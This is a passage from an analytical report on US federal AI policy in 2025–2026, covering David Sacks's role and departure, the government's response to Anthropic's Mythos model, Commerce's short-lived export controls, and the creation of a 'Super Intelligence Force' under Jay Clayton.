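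### The charge that Sacks shut agencies out

The leaked November draft gave critics their most concrete evidence that Sacks was pushing other agencies out of AI policy. Lawyers and policymakers who read it noticed how many agencies it left out and how much power it gave Sacks, according to a Verge report reposted as Institute for Family Studies' *David Sacks tried to kill state AI laws* (2025). Critics pointed out that OSTP was among the missing offices. The draft, as quoted in The New American's *Trump Eyes National AI Rules Overriding State Authority*, assigned Sacks and the White House's director of legislative affairs to write the proposal for Congress. In the signed order, Trump replaced the director with Kratsios, which met part of the complaint. Sacks was still the only White House adviser whom the two commissions and the grant-making agencies had to consult.

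The evidence on chips is less direct. The New York Times reported that Sacks sometimes recommended policies that went against national security advice, which alarmed some of his White House colleagues. It also suggested that his policies could benefit the AI-related investments he had kept.

Sacks called the investigation a "nothing burger" and said that its anecdotes did not support the headline, according to *New report examines how David Sacks might profit from Trump administration role*. His spokeswoman, Jessica Hoffman, told The New York Times that he had formed his views by talking to many people and that none of his holdings had gained from the UAE deal. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Marc Benioff of Salesforce, whose companies have a stake in his policies, praised him on X, according to an article carried by LexisNexis. Most of these responses concern his investments and motives. Nvidia's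 spokeswoman spoke more directly about who was involved, saying that the company's main contact on foreign chip sales was Lutnick.

Some officials explained the weakness of the security agencies differently. They told The Wire China (*Walling Off China*, 2025) that the administration had gutted the NSC and lost much of its technical expertise, which left China policy to Trump's whims. "Imagine trying to build a nonproliferation regime with no physicists," one former official said. Trump had dismissed NSC staff, and Rubio had reorganised the council in May. At Commerce, export controls had come second to trade talks, and tens of thousands of licence applications were stuck. On this account, Sacks gained influence because others had removed the specialists who might have opposed him.

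That explanation fits the chip decisions better than the charge that Sacks excluded everyone else. Lutnick delayed the UAE licences for months despite Sacks's frustration, and Rubio helped stop the Blackwell sales. Sacks also faced limits inside the White House. Two people told The New York Times that he had planned for his podcast to host the July AI summit alone, until the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, insisted on a co-host.

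Disputes over ignored security advice continued after Sacks left. In July 2026 Commerce moved the UAE into the same export category as long-standing NATO allies, which gave G42 almost unrestricted access to American chips. A letter to Lutnick in August, published by the Senate Banking Committee, cited a Politico report that the White House had gone ahead despite staff warnings of major security risks.

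## Who took over after Sacks and Krishnan left, March to December 2026

Sacks gave up his post as AI czar in March 2026, and Trump did not name a successor for six months. Krishnan stayed until the end of June. In those months the administration had to decide how to handle Mythos, a powerful AI model from Anthropic, and Cabinet members with their own legal powers took over the main decisions.

### Sacks at PCAST, Krishnan at the National Economic Council

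On March 26 Sacks told Bloomberg Television that he had used up his 130 days as a special government employee, according to PYMNTS's *David Sacks Transitions From AI/Crypto Czar to Technology Advisory Committee Co-Chair*. He said that as co-chair of PCAST he could now make recommendations on "not just AI but an expanded range of technology topics".

The role was not entirely new, since Trump's January 2025 order had already made Sacks co-chair alongside Kratsios. But the council had no members until the day before the interview, when the White House published *President Trump Announces Appointments to President's Council of Advisors* (2026). Trump chose 13 technology leaders. Mitchell reported that they included Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and the investor Marc Andreessen. The members also included Google's co-founder Sergey Brin, according to the Revolving Door Project.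 Sacks thus kept the weakest of his three original roles, though the council's members were influential.

At about the same time, Krishnan took a post at the National Economic Council to work on AI, according to an Axios report summarised in Ben's Bites' *Inside David Sacks' new role shaping Trump's AI agenda*. He left Kratsios's office, where he had formally worked since the start of the term. Curi (2026), in *Trump wants an "AI Force" to fight "doomers"*, wrote that Krishnan "carried the torch" for Sacks inside the White House.

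Sacks's explanation for leaving is not quite complete. He said the 130 days belonged to the administration's first year, but the White House could have kept him for a second if it credibly expected him to stay under the limit again. Republicans were also becoming warier of the administration's enthusiasm for AI, according to the summary of the Axios report. The White House may therefore have pushed him out, or at least not tried hard to keep him. But this is a guess from the timing, and his later activity suggests that he kept much of his influence after losing the title. Curi reported in September that Sacks still talked to Trump and argued for light regulation. Sacks also seems to have stopped an executive order two months after he left.

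### Mythos and the shelved executive order

Anthropic was already in a dispute with the administration over the use of AI in federal agencies when its Mythos model drew the White House's attention. On April 17 Wiles, the chief of staff, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to ask about the model, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Chief of Staff Meets with Anthropic CEO* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worried about what Mythos could do to the financial sector. Wiles took his concerns seriously, which helped reopen contact with the company, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*.

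Senior officials disagreed about how much control the government should have over such models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, wanted tighter restrictions because they feared that China could misuse the technology, according to unnamed White House officials cited by TechCentral.ie. Wiles and Bessent preferred that companies voluntarily show the government their new models first. Wiles revealed little about her position in public. On May 6 she wrote on X that the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers" in AI and cybersecurity, according to Bloomberg Government's *Top Trump Aide Says Administration Won't Pick Winners in AI Race* (2026).

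Officials had spent months on an executive order that would have set up voluntary reviews of this kind. Trump shelved it, and The Daily Beast reported that Sacks had convinced him to do so. If that is right, Sacks blocked a policy close to what the chief of staff and the Treasury Secretary wanted, when his only White House post was on an advisory council. As czar, he had also worked by persuading the president directly.

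Wiles took charge of a group of senior officials who wanted to revive the order, according to aides quoted in *The Trump Administration Is At War With Itself Over AI Regulation*. The group included Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, who advises the president on cybersecurity and coordinates cyber policy across the government. Bessent also met Amodei and other AI executives to look for a way forward. Some aides hoped to bring back the less controversial parts of the order.

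In May, Krishnan helped broker a voluntary agreement with Google, Microsoft and xAI to give the government early access to their models, according to *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down* (Constantin, 2026). The government would have 30 days before each public release to assess the model's capabilities and security risks. The AI Action Plan assigned such checks to CAISI, so Lutnick's department was mainly responsible for testing models as well as for licensing exports.

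### Lutnick's controls on Anthropic, June 2026

On June 12 Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, ordering it not to give foreign nationals access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without a licence from his department. The order applied worldwide, including to foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report based on a copy of the letter. He cited laws that let the government control exports of civilian technology with possible intelligence uses. Anthropic took both models down.

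Critics had accused Sacks of shutting other agencies out of AI policy. Less than three months after he left, Commerce imposed these controls without interagency review. Kessler, the head of its export bureau, told a House committee in July that the law did not require it, S&P Global (2026) reported.

Anthropic had recently filed confidentially to go public, and its latest valuation was above $900 billion. People familiar with the talks told Bloomberg, in a report carried by Fortune (2026), that co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick and other senior officials to negotiate while Amodei stayed in the background, which helped reduce friction.

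Lutnick lifted the controls in two steps. In late June he decided that Mythos 5 had adequate safeguards against "diversion", which means the model reaching people who should not have it. Organisations on an approved list could use it again, as could their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Fable 5 stayed under the original restrictions, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

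On June 30 he withdrew the remaining controls on both models, as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported. The controls had lasted 18 days. He wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic for two weeks to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic said it would start restoring access the next day, in a statement quoted by Willison (2026).

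Lutnick's letter created something close to a licensing system for AI models, which Sacks, who preferred light regulation, would hardly have favoured. Axios called the system ad hoc and noted that OpenAI had also complained that government reviews of one of its models were not sustainable.

The dispute improved Lutnick's position in the administration. Some officials had considered him a liability because he went off message in television interviews and seemed unsure exactly what his department was responsible for. After the June 12 letter, a senior official told Axios, "He's fixing a problem. He's not being a problem." Within days Lutnick was leading talks on access to advanced AI models on the sidelines of the G7 summit, while CAISI's Chris Fall held technical meetings in Washington.

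### Bessent, Cairncross and Wiles

In mid-June Axios listed the officials who were now running AI policy. The main ones were Lutnick, Bessent, Wiles and Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council.

Bessent had no formal responsibility for testing AI models. But banks and operators of critical infrastructure trusted him, one unnamed source said, and Amazon went to him with concerns about safety at Anthropic. Another source thought Bessent was "the more reasonable actor" compared with Hegseth, who had been openly disdainful of Anthropic.

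This brought Bessent into conflict with Cairncross, whose office was supposed to coordinate cyber policy. Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved in the response to the new models, while Bessent and his allies in the White House thought Cairncross had not acted urgently enough. The disagreement worsened after the June controls, according to Axios' unnamed sources. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston said the two men were "working closely together". Cairncross was also about to lose his head of policy, Thomas Lind.

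Wiles's role is less clear. Axios wrote that she was not typically involved in day-to-day AI policy, but the aides who described the effort to revive the executive order said she had taken charge of it. Both accounts can be accurate. She does not seem to have followed AI closely, but she could bring quarrelling officials together, and many were quarrelling in the spring of 2026. Nobody else in the White House had been appointed to bring them together since Sacks left.

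Baasch came closest to being a successor to Sacks and Krishnan. He had worked with both to influence AI legislation in Congress and push for federal preemption of state AI laws. Constantin reported that Krishnan left at the end of June to start an outside AI policy institution. Sacks praised Krishnan's work on "policy initiatives and international diplomacy". Baasch therefore inherited the preemption campaign while Congress was stalled on it.

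### Kratsios and Rubio in the background

The Axios list includes neither Kratsios nor Rubio, although both had signed the AI Action Plan less than a year earlier. Kratsios still led PCAST with Sacks, but his office, OSTP, had lost two of its main people on AI, Dean Ball and Krishnan. OSTP's influence had come largely from writing and coordinating policy documents. The disputes of 2026 were about whether to restrict particular models within days, and OSTP could not grant or withhold licences.

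Rubio's State Department had no formal part in the June controls, since Commerce held no interagency review. The Action Plan had given State the lead in building a global AI alliance, but Lutnick led the G7 talks on access to models. Rubio was still Secretary of State in November, when he publicly congratulated a new cyber official, but there is little public evidence of what he did on AI in between. He may have been more active in private, as he was when he advised Trump against the Blackwell sales.

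### The Super Intelligence Force

On the weekend of September 19, Trump announced that he would create an "AI Force", modelled on the Space Force from his first term, and would soon name a new AI czar. He invited "High I.Q." people to apply. The news surprised his advisers, Curi reported. Curi's possible candidates included Krishnan, Cairncross, Michael and Scott Kupor, the director of the Office of Personnel Management, who had been Andreessen Horowitz's first employee. People close to Sacks thought he was unlikely to return. Curi also thought conflicts of interest might lead Trump to choose someone already in government, since many industry candidates held shares in private AI companies.

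On October 4 Trump chose an insider, director of national intelligence Jay Clayton, to head what he now called the Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is his preferred term for AI). Clayton had taken over the intelligence post in August. He was previously the top federal prosecutor in Manhattan and, before that, chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to NPR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). In September he had called AI a "national security issue" and rejected calls to pause its development.

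The czar's job went to Clayton, who held a Senate-confirmed post at the head of the intelligence agencies, whereas Sacks had been a part-time adviser who needed ethics waivers for his investments. But Clayton's task as czar was similar to the one Trump first gave Sacks, which was to coordinate departments that keep their own powers.

Trump told the Force to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure. Days earlier, AI executives had met him at the White House and signed a voluntary accord on internal and external reviews of their work. The Force's members included:

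- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission
- Emil Michael and Scott Kupor
- Vice President JD Vance and Bessent, according to Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*
- Hegseth and Sacks, according to Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*

Ruberry described Ferguson and Clayton as leading the Force together, but NPR and the Associated Press named only Clayton as leader. The Force was to report to Trump and Wiles, according to the Associated Press report in Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Neither that report nor NPR's mentions Lutnick, Rubio or Kratsios, though neither claims to name every member.

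Ruberry wrote that the Force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should be responsible for. If the 120 days began with the announcement, the report is due on February 1, 2027.

Sacks's seat gave him an official role in AI policy again, beyond PCAST. By then his views had become harder to interpret. NPR wrote that he had backed warnings from Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman and the idea of slowing AI development. But in the post NPR quoted, he told the technology leaders to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission" to slow down. An opponent of regulation might write the same thing, since it leaves the decision to the companies.

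### The changes of November 2026

Republicans lost control of Congress in the November midterm elections. A few days later, on November 6, Trump announced that Stephen Miller, a deputy chief of staff, would replace Susie Wiles on November 9 and that she would move to Trump's political operation (Whisnant, 2026, *Stephen Miller takes over Trump White House as Susie Wiles shifts roles*). The White House (2026) confirmed the appointment the same day.

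This removed the official who had held the rival groups together in the spring. It also changed who the Force reported to, presumably to Miller, who took over the job. Sacks also lost an ally in Wiles, whom he had taken care to win over.

Trump then announced on November 19 that he was replacing Cairncross as national cyber director. Miller had reportedly pushed for the change, arguing that Cairncross, a former Republican National Committee executive, lacked the credentials for the job (Matishak, 2026, *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership*). At the time, the country was dealing with several technology failures, including a nationwide halt to flights and a global outage of Microsoft's Outlook email service. Clayton told Congress that the outages appeared to have unrelated technical causes.

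Trump first made Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, acting director of the cyber office. Within days he decided to nominate her for the permanent post and made Clayton acting director until the Senate confirms her (Starks, 2026, *Kirsten Davies to become national cyber director nominee*). In the meantime, Davies will work under Clayton as a senior adviser. A White House official said Clayton had already worked closely with the cyber office, the National Security Council and the National Security Agency in his AI role (Isenstadt and Curi, 2026, *Trump's top intelligence official is also taking charge of cyber policy*).

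At the start of December, Clayton was therefore director of national intelligence, AI czar and acting national cyber director. He could hold the cyber post for some time, because Davies needs Senate approval and Democrats will control the Senate from January.
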